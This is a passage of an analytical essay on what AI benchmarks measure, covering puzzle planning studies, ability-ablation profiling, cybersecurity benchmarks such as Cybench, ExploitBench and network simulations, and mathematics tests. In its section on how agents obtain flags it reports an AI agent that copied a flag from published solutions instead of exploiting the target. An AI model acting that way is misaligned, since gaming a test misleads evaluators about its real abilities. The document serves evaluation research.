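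Supplying the plan didn't help, which by the logic of the multiplication example suggests that planning wasn't what limited these models. Sinha and colleagues agree, and point out that the models follow the right plan for many moves before they go wrong. A constant error rate per move would produce something much like a collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets 99.73% of moves right would solve seven disks 71% of the time, eight disks 50%, nine disks 25% and ten disks 6%. The actual errors were less regular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, whereas a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same place in both.

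Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the puzzles had been badly set and scored. The clearest mistake was in River Crossing, where models scored zero for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles, those with six or more pairs and a three-person boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives five pairs as the limit for a boat of that size. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger puzzles from a revised version. They also note that models mostly failed from three pairs on, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings.

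Lawsen wrote that the models got zeros for correctly recognizing the puzzles as unsolvable, but didn't count how often this happened. It may have been rare. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) deliberately included unsolvable tasks, and even the two models that were best at spotting them missed most of them.

Lawsen also argued that the move lists for Tower of Hanoi were too long to write out. Most of the tested models could write at most 64,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. At Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, that is enough to write out the solutions for 12 or 13 disks, but most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine. Lawsen responds that models choose to stop early, and some did write that they were stopping to avoid making the list too long. This can't explain most of the failures, because a model can shorten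 a list without making an illegal move, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks came at around move 40 of 255.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The computer carries out the steps, as the perfect tool does in the last row of the table above. Performance improved greatly with help in execution but hardly at all with help in planning, as we would expect if execution was what limited the models.

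Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't demonstrate any reasoning. That is a fair point about planning, but it also applies to their own test. If models remember the method, Tower of Hanoi mostly tests memory and execution, whether or not the prompt contains the algorithm. They tried to address this with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and giving models the algorithm didn't help there either.

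Slips in execution are a weaker explanation for failures at River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, making only about four valid crossings. It may have lacked a plan for River Crossing or failed to check the rule about agents. Models seem to fail the four puzzles for different reasons, even though the puzzles look like one test of reasoning.

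### Hard steps

These results are all for models from 2025 or earlier. Later work has achieved much better results on the same puzzles, partly by changing the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which took 1,048,575 moves. In each call, they gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. The harness repeated the call until one answer had appeared three more times than any other, and discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong.

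If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the wrong votes all agree, the right answer wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each move has a 0.999 chance of being correct, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero without voting and 99.9% with voting at k = 3. The model's knowledge and ability are the same in both cases, so a benchmark based on this puzzle would mostly measure the harness. Even here, the votes weren't fully independent. More positions than expected got two wrong answers in a row, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

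In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) also supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time, and they found a puzzle where voting can fail. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini rarely made errors at any position. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time on large boards. Voting can't correct an answer that is usually wrong. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 checkers a side, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16. Since it usually solved the longer puzzle with 16, the failures at 15 had little to do with the length of the task. The hard moves also differed between models.

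Average step accuracy can therefore be very misleading about how often a model completes a task without an error. A model that is 99% accurate at each of 100 steps does so 37% of the time. A model that always gets 99 of the steps right and always fails the remaining one has the same average accuracy but never completes the task without an error.

Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, which often exposed a wrong move. GPT-5.2 then solved boards with 17 checkers a side, which take 323 moves, 80% of the time, even at low reasoning effort. In Shojaee and colleagues' study, models without this help had collapsed at around four a side, or 24 moves. Looking ahead is usually part of planning, so this help isn't purely help with execution, even though the model already had the complete strategy.

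Newer models have also improved at Blocks World. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro solve its problems, and that a model can still find the shortest solution when a problem is too large for standard search programs.

### When one ability affects another

In many tasks, the model sees the results of its last step before it chooses the next one, so poor execution can cause poor planning. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a system that generates videos of tasks such as cooking fried rice. A planner chooses the next action from what the video shows so far, and an executor generates the next scene. Replacing the planner's choices with correct ones raised task success by 5.49%. Adding a memory without changing the planner or executor raised task success by 5.77%. It also raised the accuracy of the plans by 7.49%, because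 the planner had better scenes to work from.

The same help can also have very different effects on different benchmarks. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) had models choose a type of plan, such as a fixed sequence or a search, and then ran each type with software designed for it instead of a general-purpose loop. Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Much of the difficulty of ALFWorld evidently comes from carrying out the plan. On SWE-bench Verified, either most of the difficulty comes from something else or the new software didn't make plans much easier to carry out.

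Researchers can also remove part of a system and measure how much its performance drops. *OntoPlan* (2026) presents a robot system that combines a language model with a conventional planning program. The system completed 133 of 150 tasks, but only 47 without the planning program. Removing a tool for looking up facts about the scene lowered success by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The tasks may still depend on those facts, because the model could have found them another way. When the planning program was available, the remaining failures came mainly from misunderstanding the instructions or the scene, so once a system plans well enough, the same benchmark begins to measure understanding instead.

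Some kinds of help reduce only one kind of failure. *SIMMER* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on writing plans that a simulator then carries out. Keeping track of the state for the model reduced immediate failures, such as a step whose conditions weren't met, from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan. It didn't reduce latent failures, where a plan creates a hazard that causes trouble later (1.11 and 1.13 per plan). Checking for hazards halved the latent failures. An overall success rate would combine the two kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

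"Planning" may be more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, applied item response theory to ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about planning problems, and found two dimensions. Questions on the first are mainly about which actions are possible now and what state an action leads to. Questions on the second are about whether a goal can be reached and what every successful plan must achieve along the way. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, the first ability improved with model size and written reasoning, but the second hardly improved. Working out what state an action leads to is a large part of keeping track of a task, so the first dimension is arguably closer to execution than to planning.

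For each question, the best statistical model multiplied separate chances of success for each ability, as in the dinner example. Huang and colleagues compared it with a model that added the two abilities, which did little better than a model with a single ability. But their additive formula counts both abilities equally on every question, so it depends only on their sum and is effectively a one-ability formula. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out additive formulas like Ai2's, in which questions can depend on the abilities to different degrees.

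Sorting failures by reading what an agent did avoids some of these statistical problems, but the results depend on how the categories are defined. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) counts both a badly divided task and a wrong action by an agent with a good plan as planning errors. If most failures are labelled "planning errors", a reader would still need the subcategories to know whether the plans were bad.

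### Knowing a definition and using it

Supplying a model with facts works as a test of knowledge only if the model can use them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) examines models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it. People who can explain a concept can usually use it, but the study found that models can answer questions about a concept correctly without understanding it.

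A correct answer about a technique doesn't prove that a model understands it, which complicates the advice to test side skills separately. Suppose a model explains perfectly how to fold egg whites into a batter but then makes a flat cake. It may have learned the explanation without connecting it to anything it does, or it may understand the technique and carry it out badly. One way to tell the difference is to ask the model to judge finished examples, which requires using the concept but very little execution.

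### Disabling abilities inside a model

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried to disable one ability at a time inside a model and measured how much its benchmark scores fell. They chose ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of facts, and had o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten volunteers matched a sample of the questions to the intended ability 92% of the time.

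For each ability, the researchers estimated how important every parameter is to those questions. They multiplied the parameter's value by the rate at which the model's error changes with it, which approximates the effect of setting the parameter to zero. Then they set the most important 1.024% of parameters to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. They left the attention layers, which carry information between words, intact because damaging them made the model incoherent. After the milder damage, the model still wrote fluently but made mistakes, such as calculating that someone who walks five minutes in each hour of an eight-hour day walks 12,000 minutes in five days, instead of 200.

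The Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappears:

AIS = (P − P_damaged) / (P − P_chance)

If damage lowers a model's accuracy from 85% to 73% on a test with four options, where guessing gets 25%, the score is (85 − 73)/(85 − 25) = 12/60, or 0.20. A score of 0 means the damage made no difference, and a negative score means the model improved. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the study.

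| Benchmark | Two largest losses | Loss for the ability nearest the label |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Long-term knowledge 0.091; semantic relationships 0.087 | Quantitative reasoning 0.060 |
| LogiQA (logic) | Commonsense 0.033; temporal reasoning 0.033 | Deductive reasoning 0.019 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | Inductive reasoning 0.064; spatial reasoning 0.056 | Commonsense 0.026 |
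| Natural Questions Open (factual knowledge) | Spatial reasoning 0.094; temporal reasoning 0.094 | Long-term knowledge 0.086 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction (logic) | Quantitative reasoning 0.069; deductive reasoning 0.068 | Deductive reasoning 0.068 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that every benchmark draws on several abilities and that benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different mixtures. The two coding benchmarks in the study depended on an especially wide range of abilities. On HumanEval, disabling the understanding of semantic relationships caused a loss of 0.33, the largest in the study. They interpret this as a need for many skills, but a program can also fail because of one wrong character, so coding scores may be more sensitive to damage of any kind.

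The profiles make sense only if the parameters that Kim and colleagues disable belong mainly to the intended ability. Some results make this doubtful. Disabling spatial reasoning hurt performance on Natural Questions Open, a set of factual questions, more than disabling knowledge did. The same model wrote all ten sets of diagnostic questions, in English and in multiple-choice format, so some of the parameters that matter for one set probably matter for all of them. A natural control is to disable equally many parameters at random, or those that matter for all ten sets, and check whether this hurts the intended ability less than disabling the targeted parameters does. The paper validates its questions and its choice of layers to damage, but doesn't include this control. Kim and colleagues accept some overlap, since human abilities overlap too, and they consider the agreement between three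 models evidence that the profiles are sound.

That agreement is weak. Kim and colleagues use a similarity measure where 1 means identical profiles, and pairs of models averaged 0.64. They compare this with a reference line at 0.5, but by the formula they give, two profiles of ten randomly chosen scores would typically get about 0.8.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. When the researchers disabled contextual recall, accuracy on Natural Questions Open fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. The formula gives a score of 0.33 for that drop, but the results table lists 0.088. The researchers also report that disabling irrelevant abilities improved LogiQA performance by one to two percentage points, but the listed scores imply a gain of less than one point. Small differences between abilities in these profiles are therefore weak evidence, including for the finding that mathematics problems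 depend more on stored facts than on calculation.

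## What do cyber benchmarks measure?

AI companies report several very different tests under the label "cybersecurity" or "cyber capability". The simplest are multiple-choice questions about computer security, such as the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) are puzzles from security competitions, where the solver has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. In exploit benchmarks, the agent has to turn known flaws in real software into exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. In network simulations, often called cyber ranges, the agent has to break into a simulated organization and move from machine to machine towards a goal.

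| Kind of test | Knowledge | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Nearly the whole task, with the right answer on the page | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Methods from several fields, such as cryptography and web security | Finding an approach, and another one if it fails | Often tens of commands, on one small system |
| Exploits for known flaws | Deep knowledge of one large program, though the tester describes the flaw | A chain of stages that build on one another | Exact work over as many as hundreds of turns |
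| Network simulations | Broad, but usually less deep | Choosing a route and backing out of dead ends | Tens of steps, while keeping track of every machine reached so far |

These entries are rough judgements based on descriptions of the tests, not ratings on a common scale like ADeLe's. But the rows differ enough that a "cyber" score means little unless we know which kind of test it comes from.

### Knowing the method and getting the flag

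In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure security knowledge separately from the ability to use it. They collected 1,084 competitors' write-ups of how they solved capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, then used GPT-4 to extract the technical points and turn them into 1,996 questions with four options each. The benchmark, CTFKnow, contains these questions both with and without the options.

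GPT-4o answered 87.8% of the questions correctly with the options and 50.7% without them. Lucky guesses explain little of the difference, because a model that guessed at random whenever it didn't know would have to know about 84% of the answers to score 87.8%. Recognizing a method is easier than coming up with it, and the marking of the free answers was also strict. GPT-4 Turbo was told to accept an answer only if it would work without changes. A model that knew the right method but got a detail of the command wrong would fail, so the version without options also tests execution to some extent.

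Solving the challenges was harder still. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts GPT-4o's 88% on the knowledge questions with a 19.5% success rate on real challenges, but the second figure seems to be wrong. Ji and colleagues report no such result. Their solving experiments mainly used GPT-4 Turbo, and their baseline was 39 solved challenges out of the 100 in the InterCode-CTF benchmark. The 19.5% appears to come from dividing 39 by 200, and the survey's figure for the improved system, 36.5%, is likewise 73 divided by 200. A harder benchmark from New York University does have 200 challenges, but the baseline there was only 8 solved. Models of that period did worse at solving challenges than at answering knowledge questions, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the challenges.

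Ji and colleagues then gave the model two kinds of help: a search system that supplied relevant technical points as hints, and a better environment, with specialized tools and commands that let the model respond to a running program line by line. The table shows how many of InterCode-CTF's 100 challenges the model solved, and in how many it at least identified the flaw.

| Help | Identified the flaw | Solved the challenge |
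|---|---|---|
| Neither (original harness) | 48 | 39 |
| Hints only | 69 | 61 |
| Better environment only | 76 | 59 |
| Both | 82 | 73 |

The better environment raised the score by 20 challenges without any of the hints, so much of what looked like a lack of hacking skill was due to a poor harness. In logs from earlier studies, agents often failed because they couldn't install a missing software library.

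The better environment seems to help mainly with identifying the flaw, although Ji and colleagues conclude that it helps mainly with carrying out an attack. When the model already had the hints, adding the better environment let it identify the flaw in 13 more challenges and solve 12 more, so nearly all of the gain had appeared by the time the model identified the flaw. This makes sense, because an agent that can't open a file properly can't see what is wrong with it. Ji and colleagues ran each challenge only once, though, so differences of a few challenges could be due to chance.

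*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) found a similar gap with newer models. CAIBench combines existing and new knowledge tests, CTFs, network simulations, privacy tests, and contests in which agents attack and defend at the same time. The researchers, whose company also entered its own models, summarize the scores as 70–89% on knowledge and 20–50% on execution.

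Those percentages are hard to compare, because a test's difficulty affects the score as much as its subject does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% of CAIBench's basic CTFs, which is about what other models scored on some of the knowledge tests. Comparing how models rank on each test gives better evidence. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 scored almost the same on CyberMetric, a large multiple-choice test (88% and 87%), but on Cybench, a harder CTF benchmark, GPT-5 solved 28% of the challenges and Qwen3-32B solved 10%. Someone who saw only the knowledge scores would have expected the two models to be equally good at hacking.

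### Cybench, solved and refused

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from four professional competitions. It measures each challenge's difficulty by the time the first human team needed to solve it. According to He and colleagues, no model in the original tests solved a challenge that had taken people more than 11 minutes.

Cybench has since become too easy for the strongest models. An online edition of *Section 3* of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives success rates on 35 of the challenges: 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about the strongest models. The five capability evaluations it reported for the later Claude Opus 5 include two exploit benchmarks and a benchmark of simulated operations, but not Cybench.

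A model may now score low on Cybench because it refuses the challenges, even if it could solve them. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran 39 of the challenges three times each through the companies' ordinary interfaces. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% because it refused 106 of the 117 attempts, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all of them. The paper rightly describes Fable's zero as the effect of a policy filter, and for both of the models that refused, the benchmark mostly measured the companies' safeguards.

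They also tested defensive work, using a public exercise in which an analyst investigates past attacks from a company's security logs. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91.4% of the points. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% and GPT-5.5 earned 81.0%, although GPT-5.5 had led Opus 4.8 by 94.1% to 76.2% on Cybench, which consists of CTF tasks. Part of the defensive score may come from memory, since some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the logs. Even so, a ranking based on CTFs would be a poor guide for a company choosing a model to investigate incidents.

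### How agents obtain flags

CTFs are popular as benchmarks because they are easy to mark, since the submitted flag is either right or wrong. But an agent can get the right flag without breaking into anything. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens. The researchers ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks: Cybench, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and a set from the training site Hack The Box.

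They reconstructed each attempt from its log of commands and responses. A flag counted as backed by execution only if the log showed the agent exploiting the target before the flag first appeared in the target's output. Two language models judged the logs separately, and the main results use Claude Opus 4.8's judgements. Security researchers re-judged 92 cases without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an exploit had occurred and 86.7% of the verdicts that it had not.

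Agents recovered 1,056 flags, and 72.9% of these recoveries were backed by execution. In another 115 cases, the agent worked out the flag in its reasoning, and people confirmed that the derivation was sound. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Most of these (151) were flags that the system had left exposed, and 17 came from memory or an outside source. In one Cybench attempt, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target, so it found the organizers' published solution and copied the flag from it.

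Counting only flags backed by execution lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. (Milner and colleagues write these as percentages, but they must be percentage points, because a proportional fall would average about 27%.) This standard is harsh, since someone who solves a cryptography puzzle in their head has still solved it. If we also accept the confirmed derivations, the average score falls from 76% to 64% rather than to 55%.

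The unsupported share was largest on Cybench, at 31.0%, and smallest on CTFTiny, at 8.6%. The Cybench figure may partly reflect how Milner and colleagues ran the benchmark. Their median model recovered only 36% of the flags, far below what Kassianik and colleagues found for models that did not refuse. Milner and colleagues used a different harness and stopped each attempt once it had cost $3. In at least one attempt, the agent also couldn't reach the target, so it could only get the flag some other way. If this happened often, the unsupported share would be much lower in a working environment.

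Inflated scores do not always distort rankings. On Cybench, ranking models by recovered flags gave a similar order to ranking them by flags backed by execution (correlation 0.88), even though a large share of the flags lacked that backing. On the Hack The Box challenges, the two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation −0.06). These correlations are rough because they cover only six models, and a small change in score can reverse the order of models that are nearly tied. Still, a flawed benchmark may be less misleading about which model is best than about how often a model can break into a system.

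### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

Anthropic says that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure what the model could do. Two harder ones appeared in May 2026.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, argue that earlier benchmarks set too low a standard for success. Many gave full credit for making a program crash, which is far easier than taking control of it. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and divides the work into 16 graded steps in five tiers. The lowest tier requires only reaching the faulty code, and the highest requires running code of the attacker's choice. Programs check each step by running the model's submitted code, so a model can't pass by claiming success.

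The agent receives both a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find flaws. The agent then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Skill at finding flaws can differ from skill at exploiting them, even among one company's models. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 got better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

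Grading each step showed a difference between models that did not appear in other tests. All eight public models in Lee and Brumley's study could routinely reach the faulty code and cause crashes, but only GPT-5.5 among them managed to run its own code, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's harness. Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. Yet GPT-5.5 had scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, 71.4% to 68.6%, on a set of expert-level tasks from the UK AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI says people disagreed about the models at the time because some had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and because many of the benchmarks were so nearly solved that a better model could not score much higher.

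The tiers show how far a model gets but not which ability it lacks. A model that can crash V8 but get no further may lack information about the program, be unable to plan the next stage, or make small errors in carrying it out. Lee and Brumley gave the models feedback during the task, which helped some and hurt others. No public model reached the top tier with this feedback.

*ExploitGym* (2026) is broader, with 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. An agent succeeds only if it runs code with privileges it shouldn't have, so it gets no credit for partial progress.

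### One model at 100%, 42% and 39%

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists three scores for exploiting known flaws under one heading, cybersecurity.

| Benchmark | Flaws | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 in V8, from 2024 onwards | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | 898 in three kinds of software | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 20 in V8, all recent | 39.0% | 5.5% |

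OpenAI built the last of these itself because it was concerned that models had already encountered the older flaws. That concern is reasonable, since Lee and Brumley had published their code and the transcripts of public models' attempts four months before Astra came out, and people often write about a flaw once it has been fixed. If Astra had learned from such material, ExploitBench would partly measure its memory, and its score should be lower on flaws too recent to have been in its training data. Astra scored 61 points lower on those flaws.

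But the newer flaws may also be harder. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 may not let an attacker run code under the test's rules. If that were true of half of them, the highest possible score would be 50%, and Astra would have achieved 78% of that. The new test also calls for exploits that work in official releases of Chrome, as well as in V8.

The turn limit also matters. OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% an artefact of the 300-turn limit, and says Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. The original ExploitBench has the same limit, so the limit can't explain the gap on its own, but it would lower scores more on tasks that need more steps. Chance explains much less of the gap, because a score of 39% on 20 flaws has a standard error of about 11 points and so is still far from 100%.

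Sol's score fell even more sharply, from 78.5% to 5.5%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The new test counts only exploits that run the attacker's code. If the 78.5% includes credit for lower tiers, Sol could have earned much of it without completing many exploits. Astra's perfect score doesn't have this problem because it must include the top tier.

Prior exposure does not explain the gap between Astra's scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym well, because ExploitGym is also based on past vulnerabilities and familiarity should have helped Astra there too. A more likely explanation is that ExploitGym's 898 tasks include software and defences that Astra handles less well than V8. OpenAI could check this by reporting results on ExploitGym's V8 tasks separately. OpenAI also removed ExploitGym's six-hour time limit, but says this hardly matters because Astra and Sol work fast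 enough.

Exposure can't account for all of Astra's ability, because Astra succeeded on many of the recent flaws and found and used two that nobody had known about. It is still unclear how much exposure contributed to the 100%. One way to find out would be to test both sets on an older model, trained before any of the flaws became public. If that model also did much worse on the recent set, that would show the recent flaws are harder, and exposure would be a less likely cause of Astra's drop.

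### Operations across a network

In all the tests described so far, the agent is given a target and at least a hint that the target has a flaw to exploit. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a benchmark that removes much of this help. Irregular studies real incidents and maps the attackers' decisions, including which steps have to come before others. It then builds a new simulated organization with a similar structure and keeps it private so that solutions can't leak into training data.

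CyScenarioBench has three levels: single tasks, paths made up of several tasks, and whole campaigns with several possible routes. Agents have to choose between routes, respect constraints and recover from their own mistakes.

Comparing levels could help separate planning from execution, but the comparison has to account for how errors add up over a path. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of single tasks but fails most ten-task paths. Irregular would describe this as a failure of integration, but if the tasks are independent, even a model that always knows what to do next would complete only 35% of those paths. As in the multiplication example, only a success rate well below 35% would suggest that sequencing the tasks is a separate difficulty. Irregular also records why attempts fail, such as choosing the wrong route or losing track of the situation, but acknowledges that it still measures only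 coarsely how errors add up.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. Irregular also used FrontierCyber, which sets objectives on real software and hardware without planting any flaws.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
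| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Either there are too few challenges to tell these levels apart, or Irregular's difficulty ratings don't quite match how hard the challenges are for these models. The same doubt arose about ADeLe's scale for everyday knowledge.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own network simulations. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and was the second model to do so, after Mythos Preview. If the steps were independent and the agent could not retry, raising its reliability per step from about 95% to 99.7% would increase its success rate from 20% to about 90%.

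At that time, no model had completed Cooling Tower, the institute's simulation of an industrial control system. A later version of Mythos completed all the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder. These results show that a model can link many steps together, which CTFs hardly test. But the institute notes that its simulations don't yet include all the defences of a real network. Those defences can make a large difference. In a 2025 benchmark, every agent scored zero on the tasks that added a web application firewall, though those agents were much weaker than current ones.

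### What a high score implies for risk

A model that scores high on knowledge questions can probably explain security concepts. This matters for risk if knowledge is what a would-be attacker lacks. A high score is weak evidence that the model could carry out an attack itself, as the near-tie between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 illustrates.

A high CTF score shows more, as long as the agent really exploited the systems. But the target is isolated, undefended and guaranteed to have a flaw. The strongest models now solve nearly all of Cybench when they don't refuse, so another perfect score would add little evidence about how dangerous a model is.

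When a company publishes a patch, attackers can study it too, and many users take days or weeks to install it. A model that scores high on an exploit benchmark makes that delay more dangerous if it can reliably turn patches into exploits. A high score doesn't show that the model can also find flaws nobody has reported. In a 2024 study that He and colleagues describe, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a small set of vulnerabilities when it had their descriptions and 7% when it did not. The gap between exploiting known flaws and finding new ones is less reassuring for newer models. OpenAI says that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, and cites expert assessments in which the model attacked well-protected browsers through previously unknown flaws.

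Network simulations come closest to the harm people worry about. A model that completes them might be able to break into a weakly defended organization's network, or guide someone with little expertise through doing so. One stated aim of CyScenarioBench is to measure such guidance, but an agent's score when it works alone doesn't show how much a beginner would gain from its advice.

For all four kinds of test, what a score implies also depends on whether the model's safeguards were on. OpenAI measured Astra's exploit scores without the safeguards of the public version, which refused to create exploits at launch. Those scores are relevant to what could happen if someone got around the safeguards or was given access without them. Tests through the public interface come closer to showing what an ordinary user can get the model to do, and the same model can score near zero on them.

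## What do mathematics benchmarks measure?

AI systems settled major open problems in mathematics in 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of other results from an internal model, along with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. These results show that AI can do research mathematics, so no benchmark is needed to establish that. But benchmarks labelled "mathematics" make very different demands, so what a score shows depends on the benchmark.

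| Kind of test | Reading the problem | Recalling theorems | Finding an idea | Calculating | Writing a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems, such as GSM8K | Much of the difficulty | Hardly any | Hardly any | A few simple steps | None |
| Contests with numerical answers, such as the AIME for US school students | Little | School methods | Some, but long calculations can replace it | Often long | None |
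| Proof contests, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Little | Little beyond school methods | Much of the difficulty | Little | Decides the score |
| FrontierMath | Specialist terms | Up to research level | Varies | Often long, with a computer's help | None |
| Open problems | Specialist terms | Research level | Unknown until someone solves the problem | Varies | Depends on the benchmark |

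Recalling theorems requires knowledge, calculating is mostly execution, and finding an idea is closest to planning. These are rough judgements, like those for the cyber tests.

Models can sometimes use calculation in place of insight to solve a mathematics problem. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* discusses a 2025 AIME problem in which the parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated by 60° around the origin, and the solver must find where the old and new curves cross in one quadrant. Most models worked out the equation of the rotated curve and then solved a fourth-degree equation. A solver who notices that a reflection would give the same new curve can look for the crossing on the mirror line, y = −√3x, and only has to solve x² + √3x − 4 = 0. Both methods get the same mark, so the score doesn't show whether a model noticed the reflection or relied on the longer calculation.

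### New numbers and extra facts

A tester can find out how much one demand of a problem matters by changing only that demand. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The method of solution stayed the same, so the models had probably memorized some of the original problems or were worse at some calculations than others.

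The researchers also added statements that sound relevant but aren't, such as a remark that some of the kiwis a person picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, often because the models used these statements in their calculations, for example by subtracting the smaller kiwis. The correct calculation hadn't changed, so the models evidently had more trouble deciding which facts mattered than doing arithmetic.

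GSM8K is now nearly useless for comparing the best models, but they still make mistakes on one of its problems. A company has to move 80 flagstones, each weighing 75 pounds, in trucks that can carry 2,000 pounds. It needs four trucks, because each can hold only 26 whole stones and three can hold only 78. Dividing the total weight of 6,000 pounds by 2,000 gives the wrong answer, three. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model from 2025 that reasons at length, gave that answer. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got the problem wrong in May 2026. People get it wrong too, and such mistakes seem to be getting harder to find.

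### From a number to a proof

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require proofs. Human judges graded the full solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and the other models earned less than 5%, although models of that period did well in contests that require only a numerical answer. The olympiad problems are also harder than the problems in those contests, so the need for a proof doesn't explain the whole drop.

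Marking a single problem both ways gives a cleaner comparison. In a problem from the 2024 IMO, a snail has to cross a board with hidden monsters, and the solver must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success, which is 3. Epoch AI gave Deep Think the problem ten times. It gave the right answer four times, but its reasoning was completely wrong each time. It would have scored 40% if only the answer counted, but it scored 0% for its proofs. The problem had been public before Deep Think's training ended, so the model may have memorized the answer.

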